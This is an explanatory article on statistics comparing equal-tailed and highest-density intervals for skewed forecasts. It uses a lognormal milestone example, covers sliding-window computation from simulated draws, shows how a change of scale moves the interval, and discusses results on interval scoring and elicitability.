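# Equal-tailed and highest-density intervals for skewed forecasts

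## Forecast distributions and two ways to take a range from them

Forecasters often publish a range instead of a single number, such as 1 to 18 years until a milestone or 4,000 to 9,000 hospital admissions next week. The range usually comes from a *forecast distribution*, the probabilities that a forecaster or model gives to all possible values of the uncertain quantity. The distribution may be a formula with a few parameters, a list of percentiles or many simulated outcomes. In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) cite the Bank of England's Inflation Report as an example of the formula and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub as an example of the list.

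A range summarizes a forecast distribution with two numbers. According to Kazin (2026), in *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals*, the two most common rules for choosing them give the *equal-tailed interval* and the *highest-density interval*. Both rules give the same range when the distribution is a symmetric bell. Forecasts of arrival times are rarely symmetric, because an event that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today but can easily arrive decades late. When the distribution is lopsided, the ends of the two ranges can differ by many years.

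### A running example: years until a milestone

A forecast of the number of years until some milestone might follow a *lognormal* distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the number of years follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). In this example, the median is 5 years and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1. The forecaster is unsure by a factor rather than by a fixed number of years, so arrival in less than half the median time (under 2.5 years) is as likely as arrival in more than double the median time (over 10 years). Each has a probability of about 24 percent.

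On the logarithmic scale, the distance of an outcome of $x$ years from the median is $z = \ln(x/5)$, so $x = 5e^{z}$. Here $z$ follows the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so any table of that curve gives probabilities for the forecast.

A *percentile* (or quantile) is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. The 10th percentile of the example is 1.4 years, because the forecast gives a 10 percent chance of arrival sooner than that, and the 90th percentile is 18.0 years. The *median* is the 50th percentile, which here is 5 years.

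*Density* is probability per unit of the quantity, here per year. It is the height of the curve in the usual drawing of a distribution, and the area under a stretch of the curve is the probability of that stretch. Around year 5 the density is about 8 percent per year, so a tenth of a year there holds about 0.8 percent of the probability. The *mode* is the value where the density peaks, and the *mean* is the average of all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For this lognormal the mode is $5e^{-1}$, the median is 5 and the mean is $5e^{1/2}$.

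| Summary | Years | Density there (percent per year) | Probability of an earlier arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1.84 | 13.2 | 16% |
| Median | 5.00 | 8.0 | 50% |
| Mean | 8.24 | 4.3 | 69% |

The mode, the median and the mean can each reasonably be called "the middle" of the forecast, but the largest is more than four times the smallest. They differ this much because the distribution has a long tail towards high values, which makes it *right-skewed*. The tail has little effect on the mode, which depends only on where the curve is tallest, but it raises the mean considerably. The slowest tenth of outcomes, those beyond 18.0 years, contributes 39 percent of the mean. In a right-skewed distribution, the mode is usually the smallest of the three and the mean the largest.

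### The two definitions

Any range has a *coverage level*, the probability that it is meant to contain the outcome. Many different ranges can have the same level. An 80 percent range could leave 20 percent of the probability above it and none below, or 3 percent below and 17 percent above, or any other split. Each kind of range therefore needs an extra condition to single out one interval.

The equal-tailed interval, also called the central interval or the quantile interval, leaves equal probability below and above it. For a coverage level of $1-\alpha$, it runs from the $\alpha/2$ quantile to the $1-\alpha/2$ quantile, so the 80 percent interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. In the running example, that is 1.4 to 18.0 years.

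For a distribution with a single peak, the highest-density interval is the shortest range with the stated coverage, and every point inside it has higher density than any point outside. Kazin describes finding it by lowering a horizontal line from the peak of the density curve. The line cuts the curve at two points, and the probability between them grows as the line drops. When that probability reaches the target coverage, the two points are the ends of the interval.

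In the running example, the line starts at 13.2 percent per year. When it has dropped to 8.0 percent per year, it crosses the curve at 0.7 and 5 years, and 48 percent of the probability lies between those points. At 2.4 percent per year, it crosses at 0.3 and 11.7 years, and 80 percent of the probability lies between them, so these are the ends of the 80 percent highest-density interval.

The highest-density interval is also the shortest interval with the same coverage, which can be shown by adjusting the equal-tailed interval. The density is 12.6 percent per year at the lower end, 1.4 years, and only about 1 percent per year at the upper end, 18.0 years. If the forecaster removes one percentage point of probability at the top and adds one at the bottom, coverage stays at 80 percent. The upper end drops from 18.0 to 17.0 years, while the lower end moves only from 1.39 to 1.31, so the interval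 becomes almost 0.9 years shorter. Repeating this shift keeps shortening the interval until the density is equal at both ends, after which no further shift can shorten it.

*Computing highest density regions for continuous univariate distributions with known probability functions* (O'Neill, 2022) gives a general version of the argument, with proofs. O'Neill defines a highest-density region as the set of all points whose density is at least some cut-off, with the cut-off set as high as the required coverage allows, and proves that no closed set with the same coverage is smaller. The region is always a single interval if the density has one peak, but it can be split into separate pieces if there are several. Brehmer and Gneiting define the interval by its length and call it the "shortest interval". They note that it is never longer than the equal-tailed interval, and that the two are the same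 for a symmetric distribution with a single peak.

The difference between the two definitions is easiest to see when the density falls from the very start. Suppose the milestone has the same small chance of arriving in every instant, with a median wait of 5 years again. The 80 percent highest-density interval then runs from zero to 11.6 years. The equal-tailed interval runs from 0.8 to 16.6 years, so it leaves out the first nine months, where the density is highest.

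### Working out both ranges for the example

The bell curve has 10 percent of its probability below $z = -1.2816$ and 10 percent above $z = 1.2816$, so the equal-tailed 80 percent interval runs from $5e^{-1.2816}$ to $5e^{1.2816}$ years, or 1.39 to 18.01. These ends are the median divided and multiplied by 3.6. For a 50 percent interval $z$ is 0.6745, and for a 90 percent interval it is 1.6449.

The highest-density ends need the density per year. For this lognormal it is

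$$f(x) = \frac{1}{x\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/2}, \qquad z = \ln(x/5).$$

Substituting $x = 5e^{z}$ turns the factor $1/x$ into $e^{-z}/5$, so the part that varies is $e^{-z - z^2/2}$. Completing the square gives

$$-z - \frac{z^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{(z+1)^2}{2},$$

and so the density per year is proportional to $e^{-(z+1)^2/2}$. That expression is symmetric about $z = -1$, which is the mode. Two points have equal density when they lie equally far from $-1$ on either side, so the ends of the highest-density interval must have the form $z = -1-d$ and $z = -1+d$. The only thing left to find is the distance $d$ that produces the right coverage:

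$$\Phi(-1+d) - \Phi(-1-d) = 0.80,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. No neat formula exists for $d$, but a spreadsheet finds 1.8495 in a moment. The ends are then $z = -2.8495$ and $z = 0.8495$, or 0.29 and 11.69 years.

The minus one comes from the factor $1/x$, which appears because density is measured per year. A one-year step is proportionally larger around year 1 than around year 20, so a given share of probability is more concentrated in the early years than in the late ones.

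| Coverage level | Equal-tailed interval (years) | Width | Highest-density interval (years) | Width | Probability below and above the highest-density interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 to 9.8 | 7.3 | 0.6 to 5.3 | 4.6 | 2.0% and 48.0% |
| 80% | 1.4 to 18.0 | 16.6 | 0.3 to 11.7 | 11.4 | 0.2% and 19.8% |
| 90% | 1.0 to 25.9 | 24.9 | 0.2 to 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.05% and 9.95% |

The 80 percent highest-density interval is almost a third shorter than the equal-tailed one because it splits the excluded probability unevenly. As the last column shows, only 0.2 percent lies below the interval and 19.8 percent lies above it, so nearly all the risk of a miss comes from a late arrival. The chance of an arrival after 11.7 years is therefore about twice the one in ten that a reader might assume from "80 percent: 0.3 to 11.7 years".

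The two ranges differ more when the forecast is wider. For any lognormal, the highest-density interval is symmetric about $z = -\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm and $z$ is now measured in units of $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ were 0.25 instead of 1 and the median were still 5, the 80 percent ranges would be 3.6 to 6.9 years (equal-tailed) and 3.4 to 6.5 years (highest-density). Few readers would care about that difference, but the choice of rule starts to matter when a forecaster is unsure by a factor of two or more.

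Some authors use a third construction, the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, but it suits skewed forecasts poorly. In the example, the standard deviation is 10.8 years, and the multiple that would give 80 percent coverage under a bell curve is 1.28, so the range runs from minus 5.6 to 22.1 years and starts more than five years before the forecast was made. In a blog post, *Probable Points and Credible Intervals, Part 1*, Bååth (2014) pairs each kind of range with a point: the mode with the highest-density interval, the median with the quantile interval and the mean with the standard deviation. He warns that the standard-deviation range can stretch into regions of low probability. He also says that these pairings are not required, and he plots medians with highest-density intervals himself.

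### Reading both ranges off simulated outcomes

Many forecasts come from a simulation with uncertain inputs rather than a formula. Running the simulation thousands of times produces thousands of simulated outcomes, called *Monte Carlo draws*. Both ranges can be computed directly from the sorted draws.

Ten draws are far too few for real use but enough to show the two procedures. Suppose a model yields these arrival times, in years, already sorted:

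1.0, 1.8, 2.5, 3.4, 4.4, 5.7, 7.4, 9.8, 14.1, 25.9

The 80 percent equal-tailed interval leaves out the lowest and highest of the ten draws and runs from 1.8 to 14.1 years. The 80 percent highest-density interval is the narrowest window that holds eight consecutive draws. The three possible windows are 1.0 to 9.8 (8.8 years wide), 1.8 to 14.1 (12.3 years) and 2.5 to 25.9 (23.4 years), so the highest-density interval is 1.0 to 9.8 years.

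With a realistic number of draws the steps are the same.

1. Sort the $N$ draws from smallest to largest.
2. For the equal-tailed interval, read off the draws at positions $(\alpha/2)N$ and $(1-\alpha/2)N$, which is the rule in *Bayesian Estimation of Hardness Ratios*, a paper on measurement in X-ray astronomy. With 10,000 draws and 80 percent coverage, those are the 1,000th and the 9,000th.
3. For the highest-density interval, compute the width of every window of 8,000 consecutive draws (1st to 8,000th, 2nd to 8,001st, and so on up to 2,001st to 10,000th) and keep the narrowest.

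Step 3 is the standard method in statistical software. *Highest Posterior Density intervals* (Bates), the help page for one widely used function, describes the result as the shortest interval between two draws that holds the required share of the sample, provided the distribution is not severely multimodal. When there are several well-separated peaks, the shortest single interval can include a region of low density between them, and then it is not a highest-density interval.

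The sliding window also works when the forecaster has a formula for the percentiles. O'Neill calls this the "left-right" method, as opposed to the "up-down" method of lowering a line. Let $\theta$ be the probability left below the range and $Q$ the function that turns a probability into a percentile. The width of an 80 percent range is then

$$W(\theta) = Q(\theta + 0.8) - Q(\theta),$$

and its slope is $1/f(U) - 1/f(L)$, where $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper ends. The slope is zero exactly where the densities at both ends are equal. O'Neill also shows that, as long as the range spans the peak, the width as a function of $\theta$ is a curve with a single lowest point, so a computer that walks downhill cannot get stuck in the wrong place. He recommends starting the walk at the equal-tailed interval. Here is the walk for the running example:

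| Probability left below | Lower end (years) | Upper end (years) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.77 | 25.90 | 24.13 |
| 10% (equal-tailed) | 1.39 | 18.01 | 16.62 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 14.10 | 13.13 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 12.03 | 11.54 |
| 0.2% (highest-density) | 0.29 | 11.69 | 11.40 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 11.60 | 11.60 |

The curve is very flat near its minimum, with the width changing by no more than 0.2 years as the start of the range moves from zero to half a year. This is a practical nuisance with simulated outcomes, because small random differences in the draws can determine which of several ranges of nearly equal width is narrowest.

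Liu, Gelman and Zheng (2013), in *Simulation-efficient shortest probability intervals*, measured the size of the problem by drawing 500 values from a known distribution, computing the shortest 95 percent interval and repeating this 20,000 times. They did this for symmetric distributions and for a right-skewed one. The raw shortest window tended to be too short, and its coverage fell below the stated 95 percent more often than that of the other methods, because picking the minimum of many noisy widths favours windows that are narrow by luck. Equal-tailed intervals from the same draws had coverage closer to 95 percent. Liu and colleagues propose replacing each end of the window with a weighted average of neighbouring draws, which performed better than the raw window in all their tests. They concede that it may be simpler to double the number of draws when draws take little compute.

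R Documentation's *Highest (Posterior) Density Interval*, the manual page for another common function, seems to suggest the opposite. The function reports actual draws without interpolating between them, and the manual describes the results as conservative, "too wide rather than too narrow". Both effects can occur at once, since not interpolating widens the interval by at most a gap between neighbouring draws, while searching for the shortest interval narrows it. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, with 500 draws, the narrowing was clearly the larger effect. The manual also recommends 10,000 independent draws for a 95 percent interval, fewer for 80 percent and many more for 99 percent. Independence matters because some simulation methods produce draws that resemble the ones before them. Liu and colleagues mention problems where hundreds of thousands of steps are worth only about 500 independent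 draws.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes that the equal-tailed interval is typically easier to compute than the highest-density interval, particularly when a formula or a good approximation for the percentiles is available. When both are computed from draws, the difference in effort is slight, but they still differ in noise.

A forecast over whole calendar years can have several equal-tailed ranges, because a percentile may fall exactly on the boundary between two years. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example in which the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 10, 40, 40 and 10 percent. At a stated level of 80 percent, four ranges qualify as equal-tailed: 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3. Their true coverage runs from 80 to 100 percent. When a forecast spreads its probability over several decades, each year holds much less of it, and the ambiguity shrinks to about a year at either end.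 The ambiguity can matter for near-term forecasts, where one calendar year may hold a fifth of all the probability.

### Why a forecast range is not a confidence interval

A confidence interval is a range for a measured quantity with a fixed true value, such as the average height in a population, though news reports often use the term for any range around an estimate. Its level describes the procedure that produced it. If researchers repeatedly took new samples and computed a 95 percent confidence interval from each, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true average. A forecast range describes one outcome that has not happened yet, and its level is the probability that the forecast distribution gives to that range. In the running example, 10,000 independent draws give a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean of roughly 8.0 to 8.5 years, and a million draws would narrow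 it to about 8.22 to 8.26. The 95 percent equal-tailed range for the arrival itself is 0.7 to 35.5 years, and more draws will not shrink it, because it reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the world, not simulation error. A survey of experts can likewise correctly report a tight confidence interval for the average answer and a very wide range for the arrival date.

The forecast range is closely related to the Bayesian *credible interval*, which contains an unknown parameter with a stated probability. Much of the literature on equal-tailed and highest-density intervals deals with credible intervals, and the term "highest posterior density" comes from that literature. The posterior is the distribution of a parameter given the data. The same definitions and methods apply to forecasts.

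A forecaster's ranges have good *calibration* when the share of outcomes that fall inside them matches the stated coverage. One outcome is not enough to judge this. If the milestone arrives after 20 years, it falls outside both 80 percent ranges in the table above, but a well-calibrated forecaster should expect one in five of their 80 percent ranges to miss the outcome.

### Three choices behind a headline range

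Every published range has a kind, a coverage level and a number of sides, even if the forecaster doesn't state them. The kind is usually equal-tailed or highest-density. A less common kind, which Brehmer and Gneiting call the modal interval, is the interval of a chosen length that contains the most probability. In the running example, the five-year modal interval runs from 0.6 to 5.6 years and contains 53 percent of the probability.

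A forecaster may state both ends of a range or only one. A *one-sided bound* is a single percentile with a probability attached, such as "at most 18.0 years, with 90 percent probability" or "at least 1.4 years, with 90 percent probability". These two bounds are the ends of the 80 percent equal-tailed interval, but each leaves 10 percent of the probability outside, while the interval leaves 20 percent.

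A headline such as "within 18 years" is therefore compatible with several different statements about the running example. Eighteen years is the upper end of the 80 percent equal-tailed interval, the 90 percent one-sided upper bound and, to within a few weeks, the upper end of the 90 percent highest-density interval. The last two nearly agree because the highest-density interval leaves almost no probability below it, so nearly all of the remaining 10 percent lies above it. A reader who knows the spread on the logarithm and sees only "18 years" and "80 percent" would recover the correct median of 5 years by assuming an equal-tailed interval, but would get 7.7 years by assuming a highest-density interval.

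## Arguments for equal-tailed and for highest-density intervals

In the running example, the equal-tailed 80 percent interval, 1.4 to 18.0 years, excludes an arrival after 1 year and includes one after 17 years. Yet the forecast gives a 10.4 percent chance to the twelve months centred on year 1 and only 1.1 percent to the twelve months centred on year 17. The highest-density 80 percent interval, 0.3 to 11.7 years, includes year 1 and excludes year 17. Whether that makes it the better range depends on what density measures, whether a scorer can reward honest ranges of each kind, and how readers will use the range.

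### Keeping the best-supported values

John Kruschke, a psychologist whose method for testing hypotheses relies on highest-density intervals, favours them for a reason that takes three steps:

1. A range should show which values the distribution supports best.
2. The density at a value measures how well the distribution supports it.
3. A range should therefore never leave out a value that has a higher density than one it includes.

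Only the highest-density interval meets the third condition, which is part of its definition. The equal-tailed interval in the running example fails it because the density is 10.9 percent per year at year 1 and 1.1 percent per year at year 17.

Kruschke's own examples concern whether data rule out a particular value, such as zero. If 2 percent of a distribution lies below zero, the 95 percent equal-tailed interval excludes zero. But if the density rises steeply at zero, zero can still be among the densest values, and Kruschke thinks rejecting it would be wrong.

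Liu and colleagues make the same point for distributions whose peak lies at a boundary. Their example is a measure of how much an experiment's effect varied between eight schools, which cannot be negative and has its highest density at zero. An equal-tailed interval leaves out the values nearest zero, which the analysis supports most strongly. The milestone with the same small chance of arriving in every instant has this shape too, and its equal-tailed interval left out the first nine months. Liu and colleagues suspect that analysts came to prefer equal-tailed intervals largely for computational reasons, since highest-density intervals were the standard before simulation became the usual method. They also admit that in one of their two applications, a study of social networks with very skewed distributions, the two kinds of interval differed little.

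### Density depends on the scale

Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, reject the second step. Density is probability per unit, so it depends on how long a unit is at each point of the scale. A band extending 5 percent either side of year 1 is about five weeks wide and holds 1.1 percent of the probability. The same percentage band around year 17 is 1.7 years wide and holds 1.9 percent. If equal proportions count as equal distances, year 17 has more support from the forecast than year 1.

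A logarithmic scale treats proportions in exactly this way. To convert a density per year into a density per unit of log-time, one multiplies it by the number of years:

$$1 \times 0.109 = 0.109 \quad\text{at year 1}, \qquad 17 \times 0.0111 = 0.189 \quad\text{at year 17}.$$

The general rule for a new variable $Y = g(X)$, with inverse $X = h(Y)$, is

$$f_Y(y) = f_X(h(y))\,|h'(y)|.$$

The factor $|h'(y)|$, called the Jacobian, corrects for the stretching of the scale. Converting years to months changes all densities by the same factor, and converting years elapsed to calendar dates doesn't change them at all. The highest-density interval therefore covers the same outcomes after either conversion, but any curved transformation can move it.

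We can calculate how far the interval moves in the running example. Suppose the milestone needs a fixed amount of work and one forecaster thinks in terms of speed, the share of the work that people finish per year. Speed is then 1 divided by the number of years, and it also follows a lognormal distribution. Three forecasters with identical beliefs could take the densest 80 percent on three different scales.

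| Scale | Highest-density interval on that scale | The same interval in years | Probability of an earlier and of a later arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.3 to 11.7 | 0.3 to 11.7 | 0.2% and 19.8% |
| Logarithm of years | 0.33 to 2.89 | 1.4 to 18.0 | 10% and 10% |
| Share of the work per year | 1.2% to 46.8% | 2.1 to 86.4 | 19.8% and 0.2% |

On the logarithmic scale the forecast is a symmetric bell curve, so its highest-density interval equals the equal-tailed one. On the speed scale the long tail lies towards high speeds, which correspond to early arrivals, so the highest-density interval excludes the earliest arrivals and extends to 86 years.

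The equal-tailed interval is 1.4 to 18.0 years for all three forecasters. The proof takes one line. Let $g$ be any strictly increasing function and let $q$ be the 10th percentile of $X$. Because $g$ keeps the order of values, $X \le q$ happens exactly when $g(X) \le g(q)$, and therefore

$$P(g(X) \le g(q)) = P(X \le q) = 0.10.$$

So $g(q)$ is the 10th percentile of $g(X)$, and the same argument works for every other percentile. A decreasing function such as $1/x$ reverses the order, so the 10th percentile maps to the 90th and the 90th to the 10th. The transformed interval therefore still has equal tails.

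For the ten simulated arrival times in the previous section, the equal-tailed interval drops the lowest and highest draws on any scale, because changing the scale does not change the order of the draws. The highest-density interval does depend on the scale. On the original scale it was 1.0 to 9.8 years, the narrowest of three windows. On a logarithmic scale, a window's width depends on the ratio of its ends. The ratios for the three windows are 9.8, 7.8 and 10.4, so the narrowest is the second, 1.8 to 14.1 years.

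Etz and colleagues give an example in which the choice of scale changes the conclusion. Three siblings test whether their hamster can smell if cheese is safe to eat, and it gets 32 of 47 pieces right. They agree to treat a success rate between 47 and 53 percent as guessing, and to conclude that the hamster has learned something if the 95 percent highest-density interval lies outside that band. One sibling, a psychologist, calculates the interval for the probability of success, gets 0.542 to 0.800 and concludes that the hamster has learned. Another, a physician, uses the same data, model and prior beliefs but calculates the interval for the odds of success. It runs from 1.02 to 3.61, which corresponds to probabilities of about 0.505 to 0.783. This overlaps the band for guessing, so the physician withholds judgement. Etz and colleagues conclude that anyone who reads density as plausibility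 must treat the Jacobian as if it were another source of data. They recommend the equal-tailed interval as a quick fix.

### Calendar time as the natural scale

Kruschke accepts that transforming a scale preserves percentiles but not densities. He replies that researchers choose most scales because they are meaningful, and want to know which values are credible on those scales. This argument has some force for arrival dates. Budgets, contracts and terms of office run in calendar years, so a planner has good reason to care about probability per year, and little to care about probability per unit of log-time.

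The argument has less force as a general principle. In the hamster example, each sibling uses a meaningful scale that is customary in their profession. Liu and colleagues concede that even their favourite case depends on the choice of scale. For the milestone with a constant chance of arrival and a median wait of 5 years, the 80 percent highest-density interval runs from 0 to 11.6 years on the calendar scale. On the logarithmic scale, the density is highest at 7.2 years and the interval runs from 1.2 to 22.2 years, so it leaves out the earliest arrivals, which the calendar-scale interval includes.

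The objection from units does not rule out highest-density intervals for forecasts of dates, but it limits what forecasters can claim for them. Which range is "the shortest 80 percent range" depends on the scale as well as the forecast. If everyone publishes in calendar years, their highest-density intervals are at least comparable with each other.

### Rewarding an honest range

Another argument comes from the evaluation of forecasts. Suppose the organiser of a forecasting contest asks for 80 percent ranges and, once the outcomes are known, gives each forecaster a penalty $S$ that depends on the range and the outcome. The forecasters know the penalty formula in advance. The organiser wants each forecaster to expect the lowest penalty from reporting the range that the organiser asked for.

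Statisticians call a penalty *consistent* for a summary, such as the median or the equal-tailed interval, if reporting the true summary $t$ of one's forecast distribution $F$ gives an expected penalty no higher than any other report $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_F\,S(t,Y) \le \mathbb{E}_F\,S(x,Y).$$

The penalty is *strictly consistent* if only correct reports minimise the expected penalty. The inequality must hold for every distribution in some class, because the organiser does not know what each forecaster believes. A summary is *elicitable* if it has a strictly consistent penalty. For example, the mean is elicitable because squared error is strictly consistent for it.

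The usual penalty for ranges is the *interval score*, which Winkler proposed in 1972. For a range from $a$ to $b$ with coverage level $1-\alpha$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha([a,b],y) = (b-a) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(a-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<a) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-b)\,\mathbf{1}(y>b),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The forecaster pays for the width and, after a miss, pays again in proportion to the distance. At 80 percent, each year of distance costs 10. If the milestone arrives after 20 years, the equal-tailed interval in the running example scores 16.6 for its width plus 19.9 for the miss, or 36.5 in total. The highest-density interval scores 11.4 plus 83.1, or 94.5.

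It is easy to see why this score favours equal tails. Raising the upper end by a tiny amount costs that amount in width and saves ten times that amount whenever the outcome lies above the range. The two balance when the probability above the range is one in ten. The same reasoning fixes the lower end at the 10th percentile. A forecaster who believes the running example therefore expects these scores:

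| Part of the expected score | Equal-tailed interval (1.4 to 18.0 years) | Highest-density interval (0.3 to 11.7 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 16.6 | 11.4 |
| Charge for early arrivals | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Charge for late arrivals | 14.1 | 23.0 |
| Total | 31.2 | 34.4 |

The highest-density interval gets the better score whenever the milestone arrives within 12.2 years, which has a probability of 81 percent. In the remaining cases, its penalties for missing are so much larger that it scores worse on average. A forecaster who gave the shortest 80 percent range when asked for it would expect to score more than 3 points worse.

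Brehmer and Gneiting show that the equal-tailed interval is elicitable with a large family of penalties, each the sum of a penalty for the lower percentile and one for the upper percentile. Simple requirements narrow this family to the interval score, up to rescaling. For example, it is enough to require that the penalty treat early and late misses alike and stay the same when the range and the outcome shift by the same number of years.

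An organiser who drops these requirements can apply the formula to the logarithms of the years, so that a miss by a factor of two receives the same penalty at any distance. The best report is still 1.4 to 18.0 years, because taking logarithms preserves percentiles. On that scale, the expected score is 3.5 for the equal-tailed interval and 4.8 for the calendar-time highest-density interval, which is also the wider of the two.

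The interval score is strictly consistent only for distributions with a finite mean, according to *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026). This is a problem for arrival forecasts, because a forecaster who gives the milestone a 5 percent chance of never arriving has an infinite expected score for every finite range. The organiser can avoid this by scoring a bounded increasing function of the years, since strict consistency then requires only that the transformed outcome have a finite expected value.

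### Looking for a score that rewards the shortest range

Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, asked whether a researcher can compare intervals without knowing how the forecasters chose them. The researcher has the outcomes and two long series of intervals with the same stated coverage. If the misses in both series are independent and occur at the stated rate, the standard advice is to prefer the series with the shorter intervals. That advice fails when coverage is slightly off, as it usually is. Under the strict version of the rule, any series that falls short of its stated coverage gets an infinitely bad score, so the researcher cannot rank two such series.

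A softer version adds a fixed penalty for each percentage point of missing coverage, but the researcher would have to know the forecast distribution to set the right penalty. Near 80 percent coverage, the forecaster in the running example can shorten the highest-density interval by 0.42 years for each point of coverage given up, so a penalty of 0.42 years per point is just enough to keep that forecaster honest. A second forecaster with the same spread on the logarithmic scale and a median of 10 years can shorten the interval by twice as much per point. Under the same penalty, the second forecaster does best by reporting a range with only 66 percent coverage as an 80 percent interval.

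Reweighting the interval score runs into the same difficulty. Askanazi and colleagues point out that, with separate penalties for early and late misses, the best interval leaves a probability of 1 divided by the early penalty below it and 1 divided by the late penalty above it. In the running example, the highest-density interval is therefore optimal if the early and late penalties are about 460 and 5.1. If the standard deviation of the logarithm were 0.25 instead of 1, the penalties would have to be about 17 and 7. Askanazi and colleagues want a score that has its lowest expected value at the shortest correctly calibrated interval and that a researcher can compute without knowing the distribution. They show that several popular scores do not meet these requirements and suspect that none can.

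Brehmer and Gneiting proved that suspicion right for broad classes of distributions. One of their examples, which they take from earlier work by Frongillo and Kash, needs only two forecasts with flat stretches. At 80 percent coverage they look like this:

- Forecast A spreads 80 percent evenly over the first year, gives nothing to the second year and spreads 20 percent evenly from year 2 to year 5.
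- Forecast B spreads 80 percent evenly over the first two years and 20 percent evenly from year 2 to year 5.

The shortest 80 percent interval is 0 to 1 year under scenario A and 0 to 2 years under scenario B. If a forecaster gives B probability $\lambda$ and A the rest, the first year has probability $0.8 - 0.4\lambda$ and the second year adds the remaining $0.4\lambda$. The shortest 80 percent interval is therefore 0 to 2 years for any positive $\lambda$, however small.

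Suppose that a strictly consistent penalty existed. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the expected penalty for reporting 0 to 1 minus the expected penalty for reporting 0 to 2. Expected values under a mixture are weighted averages, so

$$D(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,D(0) + \lambda\,D(1).$$

$D(0)$ must be negative, because 0 to 1 is the correct report under A, and $D(1)$ must be positive, because 0 to 2 is correct under B. $D(\lambda)$ follows a straight line between these values, so it is still negative for small $\lambda$, and the forecaster gets a lower expected penalty for the wrong report. If $D(0)$ were $-1$ and $D(1)$ were $+1$, a forecaster with $\lambda = 0.25$ would do better by reporting 0 to 1 year, which holds only 70 percent of the probability. Every penalty has this problem, because the correct report changes abruptly as soon as $\lambda$ exceeds zero, while the expected penalty changes gradually.

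By contrast, the lower end of the equal-tailed interval moves smoothly from 0.125 to 0.25 years as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, and the upper end stays at 3.5 years.

Brehmer and Gneiting show that there is also no strictly consistent penalty when forecasters may report any interval with the stated coverage, wherever it lies. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) repeats both negative results and adds that even the width of the shortest interval is not elicitable.

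### How far the result reaches

The flat stretches in the example may look artificial, so Brehmer and Gneiting also prove a more general theorem. It applies when the class of possible forecasts contains a distribution with an empty gap just beyond the end of its shortest interval, along with that distribution's shifted and rescaled copies and their mixtures. For coverage above 50 percent, one can build such a distribution from shifted and rescaled copies of any distribution with a bounded range. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (2019) has a similar theorem for any class that contains all distributions with a bounded density.

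Both theorems show that no single penalty works for everyone in a large class. For symmetric, single-peaked distributions, the shortest and equal-tailed intervals coincide, so an organiser who knew that all forecasters held such distributions could use the interval score to reward both. The theorem of Brehmer and Gneiting also does not cover classes in which every distribution has positive density everywhere, because these distributions have no gaps. The most important of these classes are mixtures of a few bell curves, called *Gaussian mixtures*, a common way to combine the views of several forecasters. Brehmer and Gneiting named this case as an open problem in 2020, and it appears to be open still.

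Two related results concern the mode, which the shortest interval approaches as the coverage level falls towards zero. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, prove that the mode is not elicitable even if every forecast has a continuous density with a single peak. Their proof moves a barely visible peak from one point to another on a nearly flat density, which moves the mode but hardly changes the expected penalties. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) gives a further negative result for the mode within Gaussian mixtures.

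These results make a positive answer for the shortest interval look less likely, but they don't settle the question, because a summary can be elicitable even when its limit is not. The modal interval, whose length is chosen in advance, also shrinks to the mode as its length goes to zero, yet Brehmer and Gneiting show that it is elicitable at every positive length. Its penalty is 1 if the outcome falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise.

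In a scored contest with hundreds of questions, the theorem is a strong reason to ask for equal-tailed ranges. It matters much less for a single published forecast that nobody will score. Either way, a reader with enough outcomes can check the stated coverage of both kinds of range by counting how many outcomes fall inside.

Diebold (2020), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, welcomed the negative result as major progress and concluded, as his earlier paper with Askanazi had, that forecasters should publish full distributions. Scorers can rank these distributions using well-understood rules, such as the logarithm of the density at the outcome. Brehmer and Gneiting agree that full distributions are the gold standard.

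### Objections to the scoring argument

Cooke (2022), in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, objects that the interval score gives different scores to ranges that look equally good. If an outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the ranges 0.05 to 0.95 and 0.1 to 1 both have a width of 0.9 and a coverage of 90 percent, but their expected scores are 0.95 and 1. The calculation is correct and shows that the score is built to favor equal tails. A defender of highest-density intervals can fairly say that a penalty designed for equal-tailed intervals is no evidence against the alternative. The non-elicitability result answers this objection because it covers every penalty.

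Cooke also shows that the score can reward dishonest answers if experts may choose their own coverage level. For the same flat forecast, an expert who names the single point 0.5 and claims 40 percent coverage for it expects a score of 0.833, which is better than the 0.95 expected for an honest 90 percent range. The organiser must therefore fix the level in advance.

Elicitability is also not enough to make a range useful. *Mean-Tilted Intervals* (De Leon, Prado and Sansó, 2026) studies a third kind of interval, which has the stated coverage and in which the average outcome equals the average of the whole distribution. The paper shows that this interval is elicitable for distributions with a finite variance and a positive, continuous density, because a suitable penalty has its unique minimum there. In the running example, the interval with 80 percent coverage runs from 2.0 to 34.8 years, three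 times as wide as the highest-density interval. It leaves 17 percent of the probability below it and excludes the mode, at 1.84 years. Few people would choose it to describe when the milestone will probably arrive. An argument for the equal-tailed interval therefore has to combine elicitability with another advantage, such as the fact that readers can easily understand a one-in-ten chance on each side.

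### Simulation noise in the ends

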